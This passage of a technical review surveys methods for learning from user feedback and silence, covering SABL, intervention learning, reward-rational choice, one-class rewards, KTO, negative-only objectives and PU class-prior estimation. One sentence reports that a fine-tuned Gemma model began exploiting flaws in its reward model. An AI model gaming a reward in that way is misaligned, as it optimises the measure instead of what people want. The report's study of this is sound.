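The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that treat feedback as a number. Both score a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, and choose the action with the highest average. M−0 ignores silence, while M+0 counts it as zero. *Learning Something from Nothing*, an earlier paper on the same project by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, points out that zero is ambiguous, because it is better than a punishment but worse than the reward another action might have earned.

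SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for M−0 and 19% for M+0. SABL assumed in this study that every teacher was balanced, so it ignored silence just as M−0 did. Its advantage must therefore come from how it handled explicit feedback, and is not evidence that interpreting silence helps. For example, SABL used only the last reaction to each action, so a teacher could correct a slip immediately, whereas the other two algorithms added up all her reactions. M+0 counted silence as zero instead of ignoring it, which seems to have made little difference.

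The second volunteer study is a proper test because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignored silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both took about the same time to get half or three-quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This fits the explanation, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what a teacher's silence means.

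Only 26 people completed a session in this study. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which is close to ideal for I-SABL, so the gain would probably be smaller with teachers like the paid workers, who mostly reacted to everything.

Tests with simulated teachers show what happens when the assumed strategy is wrong. In a larger task, an agent had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the teacher wanted on a 15-by-15 grid. The table gives the average number of steps this took. "Failed" means the algorithm did not learn the behaviour in most runs.

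| Algorithm | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | failed |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence slowed learning, but taking it to mean the opposite of what the teacher meant usually prevented learning. I-SABL avoided both problems and was never far behind SABL given the right strategy from the start. It also needed only about 15 explicit reactions from the punishment-focused teacher, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one, because a punishment-focused teacher has little to react to when the agent is doing well. The simulated teachers followed the algorithms' model exactly, so these results are weak evidence about people who don't.

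### Teachers who are not sure

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object to the assumption that each situation has one correct action and all others are equally wrong. Someone choosing a reading lamp's brightness may be happy with any of several nearby settings and unsure which she likes best.

In their model, the chance of a reward is highest at the preferred action and falls along a bell curve as actions get further from it, while the chance of a punishment rises. The remaining probability is the chance of silence. Suppose a teacher rewards her favourite lamp setting 90% of the time and punishes even the worst settings only 30% of the time. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of one setting, she is silent about 10% of the time at her favourite setting, 33% one setting away and 62% two settings away. Her silence therefore suggests how far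 the lamp is from her favourite setting.

Their algorithm beat I-SABL in two studies with 40 people each. One used a version of the dog game, and the other used a real lamp with ten brightness levels. In the lamp study, their algorithm took an average of 6.0 steps per situation to reach a setting people were happy with, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL and 14.7 for a method that scored silence as zero. When people chose the brightness directly, they took 7.9 steps, partly because they overshot and had to compare similar levels.

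The comparison does not isolate the effect of how each algorithm treats silence, because the new algorithm also used the order of the levels. A reaction to one level affected its estimate for the next, while I-SABL treated the ten levels as unrelated. People in the lamp study also gave "no feedback" by pressing a button with that label, so they had noticed the light and decided not to judge it. A developer can't assume the same about someone who presses nothing.

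### When the rewards dry up

Even attentive teachers may give less feedback as the system improves. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues) describes a software agent that learned from users of the online community LambdaMOO. Over five months it received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, or about 12 each. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a later account of the project, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), as its source for saying that people give more rewards than punishments and stop rewarding an agent once it seems to have learned the task.

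This causes trouble for a learner that scores silence as zero, as M+0 does. Suppose a teacher rewards an action five times, decides that the agent has learned it, and says nothing the next 15 times. The average for that action falls from 1 to 0.25. If another action was tried twice and rewarded once by accident, its average is 0.5, and the agent will switch to it, dropping a good habit because the teacher stopped praising it.

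I-SABL can also go wrong because it assumes one pair of values for μ+ and μ− throughout the session. Early on, silence may mean that the agent made a mistake, and later it may mean that the teacher no longer sees any need to comment. An algorithm that fits a single strategy will mix these two meanings. In the first volunteer study, the strategy changed between the first and second half of about 15% of sessions. One participant ignored mistakes throughout but began to reward correct moves only some of the time as the dog improved. Losey and O'Malley suggest that a learner could gradually forget older evidence about a person's strategy, which would help if the strategy changed slowly.

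The same problem arises with robots that people correct by hand, since a person may correct a clumsy robot differently from a skilled one. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines this possibility. If competence changes how often people step in, a developer cannot measure a teacher's habits once, early in training, and rely on that measurement later.

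### Silence in Pac-Man

Cederborg and colleagues asked 26 people to judge moves in Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets while avoiding a ghost. They watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, they pressed neither key for 30% of moves. Because everyone judged the same recorded moves, differences in the results could not come from some people seeing better play than others.

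The team then used the judgements to guide an agent that was learning the game from its own experience. They assumed that each judgement had a 70% chance of being right. If an action has d more approvals than disapprovals, the chance that it is good is

0.7^d / (0.7^d + 0.3^d).

One approval gives 70%, one disapproval gives 30%, and an action that nobody judged stays at 50%. The agent multiplied this figure by the preference it had learned from playing and used the result to choose its actions.

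Each participant first judged two videos with no instructions about silence. The team then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos. This table gives the agent's average score over 1,000 games of learning on each board.

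| Source of judgements | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful, while telling them that it would count as criticism made almost no difference. People also did better than the simulated teacher, which knew one winning strategy and penalized many other moves, including some that would also have won. That result supports the objection to assuming a single correct action.

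The team also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Reading it as "good" worked best on both boards when people had received no instructions about it. Even when people had been told that silence meant "bad", the agent learned more by reading it as "good".

Cederborg and colleagues consider two explanations. People's natural tendency to use silence to mean that things are fine may be too strong for instructions to undo. Or the result may come from the quality of the recorded moves, since the experimenters had played the games themselves and won some of them, while an agent that moves at random almost always dies. To check the second explanation, the team marked every recorded move as good, whatever the participants had done, and found that this worked significantly better than marking every move as bad. An agent that reads silence as approval therefore gets some benefit simply from preferring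 a competent player's moves to moves it knows nothing about. The team says it would need to test games with different shares of good moves to separate the two explanations.

The high share of good moves also explains why these results need not conflict with those from the virtual dog. The dog starts out knowing nothing, so it picks the right one of four edges about a quarter of the time. When the reward-focused teacher in the earlier table stays silent about such a guess, the chance that it was correct falls to 5%. Cederborg and colleagues do not report the actual share of good Pac-Man moves, but if it were 90%, a move that the same teacher met with silence would still have a 59% chance of being good. Her silence lowers the chance in both cases, but 59% is still above the 50% that the Pac-Man agent gives to moves nobody has judged. Reading the silence as "bad" would give the move a 30% chance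 of being good, which is far too low.

A learner must therefore account for both how the teacher uses silence and how good the initial behaviour was. SABL models the teacher's use of silence but initially treats every action as equally likely to be correct, which suits an untrained dog better than a recording of competent play. A chat assistant that already gives mostly good answers is closer to the Pac-Man recordings in this respect, although its users are not teaching it on purpose.

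### Not stepping in as approval

Supervisors of self-driving cars often give no rewards or punishments. They watch, and take the wheel if something goes wrong. In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues treat the supervisor's inaction as approval of the driving.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that she considers some combinations of situation and action good enough. She leaves the car alone while it stays within these, even if she would have driven differently, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves them. Suppose she takes the wheel at step 60 of a short drive. With the study's settings, the method labels the first 45 steps as good enough and the last 15 before the takeover as bad, because the car was already heading for trouble. It then learns to copy how she steers after taking over.

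The car predicts a cost Q for each action and chooses the action with the lowest cost. Training adds a penalty of max(0, Q − B) for each step labeled good enough and max(0, B − Q) for each step labeled bad, where B is a fixed threshold. These penalties push the cost of good enough steps below B and the cost of bad steps above it. A third penalty applies whenever the supervisor's own action does not have the lowest cost.

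HG-DAgger, a rival method, uses the same takeovers but learns only from the supervisor's driving. Comparing the two methods gives a fairly direct measure of what her silence and the timing of her takeovers add. In a simulator, the method that used silence and timing learned better from the same amount of driving, with less of it done by the supervisor. The results were more mixed with a real one-tenth-scale car trained to take a sharp right turn.

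| | Copying full demonstrations | Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | Takeovers and silence | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps driven by the expert before collisions stopped | over 1,680 | 223 | 311 | – |
| Total steps before collisions stopped | over 1,680 | 560 | 1,120 | – |
| Jerkiness of the final steering | 0.0090 | 0.0217 | 0.0135 | 0.0114 |

Using silence made the car's steering much smoother, but the car took twice as many steps to stop crashing as one that learned only from takeovers. Spencer and colleagues convincingly explain the smoother steering. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency has to swerve, so a car that learns only from takeovers learns to swerve, while the quiet stretches contain ordinary driving that needed no correction. However, the test was small, with only one turn and one expert.

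This approach depends heavily on the supervisor paying attention. If she is looking at her phone while the car scrapes along a wall for 60 steps, the method labels all 60 as good enough. Spencer and colleagues tested something similar in the simulator by varying how much bad driving the simulated expert tolerated before taking over. The expert had to do more of the driving if it stepped in too readily, and the car couldn't learn the task if the expert almost never stepped in. They acknowledge that supervision still requires alertness, and planned a user study to see how much of a burden it is.

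The method also assumes that taking over requires no effort from the supervisor. A real driver may put up with a slightly uncomfortable turn because grabbing the wheel isn't worth the trouble. Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants. Spencer and colleagues want a car that does not make the supervisor step in. Her inaction is good evidence that the car meets that goal, but weaker evidence that she liked the ride.

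### What doing nothing is better than

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to interpret such behaviour. It treats anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and translates each option into something the robot would do as a result. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to exp(k · r), where r is the reward of the robot's resulting behaviour and k measures how reliably she picks better options. At k = 0 she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best.

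For a robot with an off switch, the options are to press it or do nothing. Pressing it means that the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing means that it carries on. The probability that she does nothing is then

σ(k · [r(carry on) − r(stop)]),

where σ is the same squeezing function that reward models use. Doing nothing is therefore evidence that she prefers carrying on to stopping. It is not evidence that the robot is doing well. Someone may let a robot finish washing the floor badly because a floor that is half washed would be worse.

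This formula leaves out attention and effort. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that a person might weigh the robot's reward against her own effort, and say the model could easily be extended to cover this. A rough calculation suggests that both omissions matter a great deal. Suppose that k = 2 and that carrying on is equally likely to be one unit of reward better or worse than stopping. The table compares three people. One watches all the time and can press the switch without effort. Another watches only half the time. The third always watches, but for her the effort of reaching the switch is equivalent to losing two units of reward.

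| Person | Does nothing when the robot should carry on | Does nothing when it should stop | Chance that carrying on is right, given that she did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, no effort | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Watches half the time | 94% | 56% | 63% |
| Watches, effort of 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 53% |

The third person's inaction is almost worthless as evidence, although she sees everything and knows exactly what she wants. She is in a similar position to chat users who fixed a poor answer themselves because that was quicker than complaining.

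Rewards and punishments fit the same scheme, but Jeon and colleagues give the person only those two options. A reward means that she prefers what the robot did to what she expected of it, and a punishment means the reverse. To include silence, a developer would have to add it as a third option and decide what it means, which in SABL depends on μ+ and μ−. The idea that people judge against their expectations may also help explain why they stop rewarding an agent that has improved, since they have come to expect good behaviour.

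Jeon and colleagues extend the scheme to people who have several ways to react. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected its path has, in effect, also chosen not to correct it. They simulated a robot crossing a grid that contained lava. In one layout, every correction went through the lava, so a sensible person would switch the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. In another, a correction was the better choice, and the unused off switch was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

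The extra information is useful only if people choose between the options in this way. When the simulated person picked her type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed she had chosen deliberately formed badly mistaken beliefs about what she wanted and performed worse. Jeon and colleagues conclude that if people seem poor at choosing between types of feedback, it is safer for the robot to drop this assumption and learn only from the feedback they give.

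## Learning only from the feedback that was given

A developer who can't tell why people stay silent can leave the silent cases out of training. Misreading silence is often worse than ignoring it, as it was in the tests with simulated teachers. An explicit reaction also shows that someone saw the output and had an opinion about it, whereas a silent person may never have looked.

Ignoring silence may also cost little, because silence is only very weak evidence against each of the 960 silent answers in the running example.

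If the product has only a thumbs-up button, discarding the answers that got no feedback leaves the developer with 40 liked answers and nothing to compare them with. One-class methods can learn from such data because they only need to find the region that the liked answers cover.

### The smallest ball around the liked answers

Engineers use one-class methods to monitor machines because they have many recordings of a gearbox running normally and very few of one breaking down.

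Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, draw the smallest possible ball around the examples. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers that describes answer x, and let m be the centre of the ball and R its radius. In the form that Chang, Lee and Lin give in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, with some letters changed, the method minimises

R² + γ · Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − m‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every thumbs-up answer i.

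The slack ξᵢ is zero if answer i lies inside the ball, and otherwise measures how far outside it is. Slack lets the method leave out a few odd examples, such as an answer someone gave a thumbs-up by accident. The developer chooses γ, the weight on slack in the objective being minimized. Raising R² by a small amount adds that amount to the objective, but also lowers the slack of every answer still outside by the same amount. A bigger ball therefore lowers the objective whenever more than 1/γ answers are outside. With γ = 0.25, at most four of the 40 thumbs-up answers can be outside.

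Chang and colleagues prove that the ball must contain every example if γ is above 1, and that its radius shrinks to zero if γ is below 1/40. In the second case, the method rejects any answer that isn't exactly at the average of the 40 examples.

The developer's choice of γ and φ therefore determines where the ball ends. The 40 thumbs-up answers can't show whether people would dislike an answer just outside the ball, because they include no disliked answers. Tax and Duin's method can use negative examples to tighten the ball, but a product with only a thumbs-up button collects none.

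### An assumed background in place of the silent answers

Other one-class methods estimate a density. They work out how closely the examples are packed around x and, as *One-class Classification* describes, reject x if the density there falls below a threshold. For thumbs-up answers, this density is

p(x | s = 1) = p(x) · P(y = 1 | x) · e(x) / (ηc),

where p(x) is how often the assistant gives answers like x. The score therefore mixes how common an answer is, how much people like it and how readily they react to it.

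PU learning removes p(x) by comparing the thumbs-up answers with the pool of all answers. A density method has no such pool, so using its score to measure approval amounts to PU learning under the assumption that every kind of answer is equally common.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 answers are short and 100 are long. People like 320 of the short answers and 80 of the long ones, and one in ten of those who like their answer presses thumbs-up, so the developer has 32 short examples and 8 long ones. If the two kinds take up equal space, a density method scores short answers four times as high, even though people like 80% of the long answers and only 36% of the short ones. Including the silent answers would have corrected this error by showing how many answers of each kind the assistant gave.

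Leaving out the silent cases doesn't remove the effect of users' propensity to give feedback either. A one-class method trained on the hearts at Meta would place emotional conversations and goodbyes inside its learned region, and answers about tax forms outside it.

### From a region to a reward

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, turned this idea into a reward for imitation learning. They first considered a reward of 1 for any combination of situation and action that the expert might produce and 0 for any other. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and there are only a few possible actions, an agent trained on this reward will copy the expert exactly. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the agent would almost never find the exact action by chance, so it needs a reward that rises as its action gets closer to the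 expert's.

Their method, RED, gets such a reward from two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output, but only on the expert's demonstrations. Its error L(x) is then usually small for cases like the demonstrations and large for unfamiliar ones, and the reward is

r(x) = exp(−h · L(x)).

RED sets the constant h so that most demonstrations score close to 1. The reward stays fixed during training, and the agent's own behaviour never serves as a negative example. RED therefore avoids the problem with GAIL, whose discriminator learns to give low scores even to an agent that has succeeded.

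The team compared the methods on a driving task with a single human demonstration. The car had to follow a straight track with obstacles placed at random in its three lanes. The score was the distance it covered without a collision, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Average distance | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 795 | 1,576 |
| Copying the demonstration | 1,033 | 1,956 |
| Autoencoder reward | 4,378 | 7,485 |
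| RED | 4,825 | 7,485 |
| Human driver | 7,485 | 7,485 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and it also makes larger errors on unfamiliar cases. Its good result suggests that learning the expert's region matters more than how RED learns it. Both rewards were close to zero for collisions and near-collisions because the demonstration contained nothing like them. However, both methods also had an extra penalty for ending a drive far from the demonstrated region, which the other methods lacked, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the reward itself.

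On five standard movement tasks with four demonstrations each, the average scores of RED and GAIL were closer. GAIL scored much higher at making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run (4,516 against 3,072), while RED's results varied far less on a walking task. On two of the five tasks, RED also needed to start from a policy that already copied the expert, while GAIL did not. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that RED can perform poorly when the initial policy is far from the expert, and *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that it does worse when demonstrations are scarce. Both could be problems for a reward model trained on a few thumbs-up.

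### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar ground

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, detect unfamiliar situations differently, by training five policies to copy the expert, each on its own random resample of the demonstrations. The five tend to agree in situations that the demonstrations cover and to disagree elsewhere. The agent earns +1 for an action when the disagreement is within the normal range for the demonstrations, and −1 when it is higher. The agent also keeps training to copy the expert directly.

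The table shows game scores after training on three demonstrations.

| Version | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 257 | 3 | 690 |
| Disagreement only | 102 | 78 | 538 |
| Both, with unclipped disagreement | 422 | 71 | 1,266 |
| Both, with +1 and −1 | 556 | 287 | 2,033 |

The combination did much better than either part alone. Brantley and colleagues suggest that the unclipped version did worse because its reward is always negative, so the agent may learn to end the game early. The gains were much smaller on six movement tasks, most of which copying alone already handled well. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) uses the method, with the same +1 and −1 rewards, for control from camera images.

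Brantley and colleagues also show why the copying part is needed. In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of positions with a reward at the far end. At the last position before the reward, the demonstrator steps forward 90% of the time and back 10% of the time. One agent always steps back there, so it never reaches the reward. Another steps back 20% of the time and soon reaches it. Both agents take only actions that appear in the demonstrations, so RED and the disagreement reward score them about equally. Only the copying part favours the second agent, because it takes account of how often the demonstrator took each action.

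A reward model for a chat assistant would have the same weakness. It could steer the policy away from answers unlike any that people have praised, much as Xu and Denil's second classifier withheld reward in unfamiliar situations. But among answers that resemble praised ones, its score would do little to distinguish good answers from merely acceptable ones.

### Learning from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

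When a product has both like and dislike buttons, the developer has examples of liked and disliked answers, but rarely for the same prompt. This rules out direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let π(x) be the probability that the policy gives the answer in x to its prompt, and π₀(x) the probability under the starting model. The implied reward is

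r(x) = log [π(x) / π₀(x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. KTO then maximises the average of

λ₁ · σ(β(r(x) − z)) for liked answers, and

λ₀ · σ(β(z − r(x))) for disliked ones.

The reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved overall from the starting model. If the policy raises a liked answer's probability in a way that also changes many other answers, z rises too and the policy gains nothing. The weights λ₁ and λ₀ correct for an imbalance between liked and disliked answers. When there are ten disliked answers for every liked one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each liked answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a disliked one.

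They tested this by discarding up to 90% of the liked answers in a dataset. A Llama-7B model trained with KTO on the rest still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and trained Mistral-7B on it with KTO. A separate model preferred its answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the two methods may be equally good.

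*MR-Align* (2025), which builds on KTO, describes it as robust to label imbalance, and the first test does show that KTO can work with few thumbs-up. But the liked answers in that test were missing at random, so the test doesn't show whether KTO can work when satisfied people leave thumbs-up on some kinds of answer and not on others.

### With only positives or only negatives

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, give an objective that also works when one kind of label is missing altogether. The policy maximises

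α · (average of log π(x) over liked answers) − (1 − α) · (average of log π(x) over disliked answers) − β · KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The first term makes liked answers more likely and the second makes disliked ones less likely. The KL term penalises the policy for greatly reducing the probability of anything the starting model would say. The developer sets α between 0 and 1 to balance the two kinds of feedback.

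With only positive feedback, α is 1 and the policy imitates the liked answers. This is stable even without the KL term, but it can be slow. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and people like one 80% of the time and the other 40%. The liked examples then contain the two in a ratio of 2 to 1, so a policy that imitates them perfectly still gives the worse answer a third of the time.

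With only negative feedback, α is 0 and the KL term is essential. Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and people dislike only A. Without the KL term, the objective grows without limit as the probability of A falls towards zero, regardless of whether the freed probability goes to B, C or gibberish. With β = 2, the best policy never gives A, and gives B 60% of the time and C 40%, which keeps their original proportions. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so at β = 4 it still gives A a third of the time. With β below 2, the objective again has no limit.

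The value of 2 follows from the derivation by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, in which the right β for a prompt is 1 divided by the share of the starting model's answers that people dislike. That share can't exceed 1, so they say that learning from negatives alone requires a β of at least 1. The average share is 1 − η in this report's notation, so β should be about 1.7 if η = 0.4 and 5 if η = 0.8. A developer who drops the silent answers to avoid guessing what they mean may therefore still need to know how many of those answers people liked. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one β for all prompts and tune it.

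Negative labels were very useful in a test with a simulated robot arm that stacked objects. The team had 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and labeled the steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Copying all recordings | 24 |
| Good steps only | 27 |
| Copying, plus good steps | 26 |
| Copying, plus bad steps | 77 |
| Copying, plus good and bad steps | 93 |

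Copying everything also taught the robot the mistakes, and there were too few labeled good steps to compensate. The robot learned what not to copy from the bad steps. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, and found that it learned from either kind of label alone but faster from both. The version trained on both also started exploiting flaws in the reward model soonest.

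Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found a related problem in DPO. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so training can make both less likely as long as the gap widens. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody judged. They use a penalty that also covers the unjudged answers, treating these as one group to keep the computation manageable. They report that with 100 disliked answers for every liked one, the method did about as well as with balanced data.

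None of these experiments involved users who chose whether to react. Abdolmaleki and colleagues, for example, took the labels for the robot and for Gemma from a learned model. The results show that a policy can learn from one-sided or unbalanced labels if those labels are representative.

### When the people who react are different

To see what happens when they aren't, suppose the assistant that gives 500 factual answers and 500 chatty replies now has both buttons. After a factual answer, 10% of readers press a button, whether or not they liked it. After a chatty reply, 2% of satisfied readers and 20% of annoyed readers press one.

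| | Liked | Disliked | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | True approval | Approval among those who reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 250 | 250 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Chatty replies | 400 | 100 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 29% |

A developer who drops the cases where people gave no feedback will conclude that people prefer the factual answers. Collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

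If 2% of both satisfied and annoyed people had reacted to the chatty replies, the developer would have seen 8 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, which gives the correct 80%. Counting silence as disapproval would still have ranked the chatty replies lower. Dropping silence works even when some kinds of answer get more reactions than others, provided that satisfied and dissatisfied readers of the same kind of answer are equally likely to react.

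The ranking can still be correct when this condition fails. Suppose annoyed people are five times as likely to react as satisfied ones, whatever the answer. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down is then a fifth of the true ratio of liked to disliked. An answer that 70% of people like gets a thumbs-up in 32% of its ratings, and one that 90% like gets a thumbs-up in 64%. Both figures are too low, but the order is right. The order can be wrong when the imbalance differs between kinds of answer, as it did for the chatty replies.

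Differences between people can cause the same bias. Suppose a tenth of users are enthusiasts who rate 10% of the answers they get, and everyone else rates 0.5%. The enthusiasts then supply 69% of the ratings. If 80% of them like long answers but only 30% of other users do, true approval of long answers is 35%, but approval in the ratings is about 64%. This bias arises even though no individual is more likely to rate an answer she likes, because the people who rate most have different tastes. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that developers may train a model to suit "an unrepresentative subset of the population" without realising it.

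In this example, the developer could correct the bias by giving each rating from an enthusiast a twentieth of the weight of anyone else's. To calculate that weight, the developer needs the silent records, which show how many answers each person saw but didn't rate. This doesn't require deciding whether any particular silence meant approval. But the correction can't recover the opinions of users who never rate anything, and it doesn't help when a person is more likely to rate answers she dislikes.

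## Whether the hidden share of approval can be estimated

Positive-unlabeled learning needs a value for η, and inverse propensity weighting needs one for e(x), but a log of thumbs-up contains neither. Dropping the silent answers does not always avoid the problem, because the right β for training on dislikes alone also depends on η. If SCAR holds, the log gives an upper limit on η, and a further assumption can turn that limit into an estimate. If SCAR does not hold, both the limit and the estimate can be wrong.

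### An upper limit on η

The classifier that flagged 500 of the 1,000 answers flagged 36 of the 40 with a thumbs-up, or 90%. Under SCAR, it also flagged about 90% of all the answers people liked. It flagged only 500 answers in total, so people liked at most 500/0.9 ≈ 556 answers, and η is at most 0.56. This is why assuming η = 0.6 produced a count of −40 false positives.

The same calculation works for any group of answers G that the developer can pick out in the log:

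η ≤ P(G) / P(G | s = 1).

The only lower limit is the 4% of answers with a thumbs-up. Suppose people liked 400 answers. The log would look the same if they had liked only 200 and pressed thumbs-up for one in five of those, as long as the other 200 looked just like the liked ones and readers disliked them anyway. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general argument. Let p₁ be the distribution of liked answers and p₀ the distribution of disliked ones. For any share η′ below η, the developer can move the surplus liked answers into the disliked group without changing the total:

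ηp₁ + (1 − η)p₀ = η′p₁ + (1 − η′)p₀′.

Here p₀′ is the enlarged disliked group. The log contains no confirmed dislikes, so it provides no evidence for p₀ over p₀′. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) derives the same result for labeled and unlabeled examples that come from different populations.

### Assumptions that turn the limit into an estimate

The limit from a group of answers equals η divided by the share of those answers that people like. People liked 72% of the flagged answers, so with η at 0.4, the limit from that group is 0.4/0.72, or about 0.56. A group in which people liked every answer would give η exactly, and most estimators search for such a group.

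In their survey, Bekker and Davis rank the assumptions that researchers use to make η identifiable. The strongest is that liked and disliked answers never overlap, so an answer's content determines whether its reader approves. A weaker one is that everyone likes some recognisable kind of answer, often called an anchor set. The weakest is irreducibility, the assumption that no group of disliked answers has the same mix of content as the liked ones, which rules out the 200 lookalikes. But Garg and colleagues note that under irreducibility alone, an estimate may approach the true value arbitrarily slowly as the data grows.

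All of these assumptions are hard to believe about approval, because readers differ. Suppose even the most popular kind of answer pleases only 80% of its readers. Then the lowest possible limit for a true share of 0.4 is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and more data won't lower it. Irreducibility also fails, because at least a fifth of the readers of each kind of answer dislike it. The distribution of disliked answers therefore contains a scaled-down copy of the distribution of liked ones.

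### How the main estimators work

The example of the assistant that gave 900 short answers and 100 long ones shows how the methods differ. The short answers got 32 thumbs-up and the long ones got 8. The true η is 0.4. Suppose the developer can tell answers apart only by length.

Elkan and Noto train a classifier to predict reactions, then use its average prediction on held-out labeled examples as the estimate of c. Here the classifier would predict 3.6% for short answers and 8% for long ones. The average over the thumbs-up answers is 4.4%, which gives η = 0.04/0.044, or about 0.9. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari point out in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (2016) that even with unlimited data, this method is right only if the two classes do not overlap.

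In *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) use the fact that under SCAR the share of labeled cases in any group is at most c. Their method, TIcE, grows a decision tree to find the group with the largest share of labeled cases. In the example, that group is the long answers, with 8% labeled, so the estimate of η is 0.5. They report that TIcE was as accurate as the best methods of the time and about ten times faster.

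Ramaswamy and colleagues estimate η without training a classifier. They try different values of η, subtract that share of known positives from the whole pool, and check whether the remainder could be real data. In an example where long answers make up 10% of the pool and 20% of the thumbs-up, η cannot be 0.6, because long answers in the disliked remainder would have to make up 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.02 of the pool. The highest value that avoids a negative share is 0.5.

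For data with more features than length alone, Ramaswamy and colleagues represent each set of examples by its average in a space of many features, called a kernel mean embedding. They then measure how far the remainder lies from any average that a real set of examples could produce. As the subtracted share increases, this distance stays at zero up to the right share and then rises, so they estimate the share as the point where the slope passes a threshold. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size if some function stays at its minimum on the negatives and is higher on average on the positives. In practice, they set the threshold by rules of thumb.

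Garg and colleagues score every case with a classifier and calculate the limit at each possible cut-off. A strict cut-off is more likely to leave only liked answers above it, but it also leaves fewer thumbs-up to count. If the 80 highest-scoring answers in the original example are all liked and include 8 of the 40 thumbs-up, the limit is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4, which is correct. But 8 out of 40 is a small sample, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 10% to 35% instead of 20%, and the limit anywhere from 0.23 to 0.76. The method, Best Bin Estimation (BBE), therefore picks the cut-off where the limit plus a margin of error is smallest.

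A longer procedure, TEDⁿ, alternates between BBE and training the classifier. It first uses BBE to estimate the share. It then discards that fraction of the unlabeled cases, starting with the highest scores, retrains the classifier with the rest as negatives, and repeats.

### Reported errors

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on tasks where half of the unlabeled cases were positive. The table gives the average absolute error. An estimate of 0.4 or 0.6, for example, has an error of 0.1. KM2 is the better known of Ramaswamy and colleagues' two versions.

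| Task | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE | BBE | TEDⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative film reviews | 0.12 | – | – | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Photographs in two groups of five categories | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.078 |

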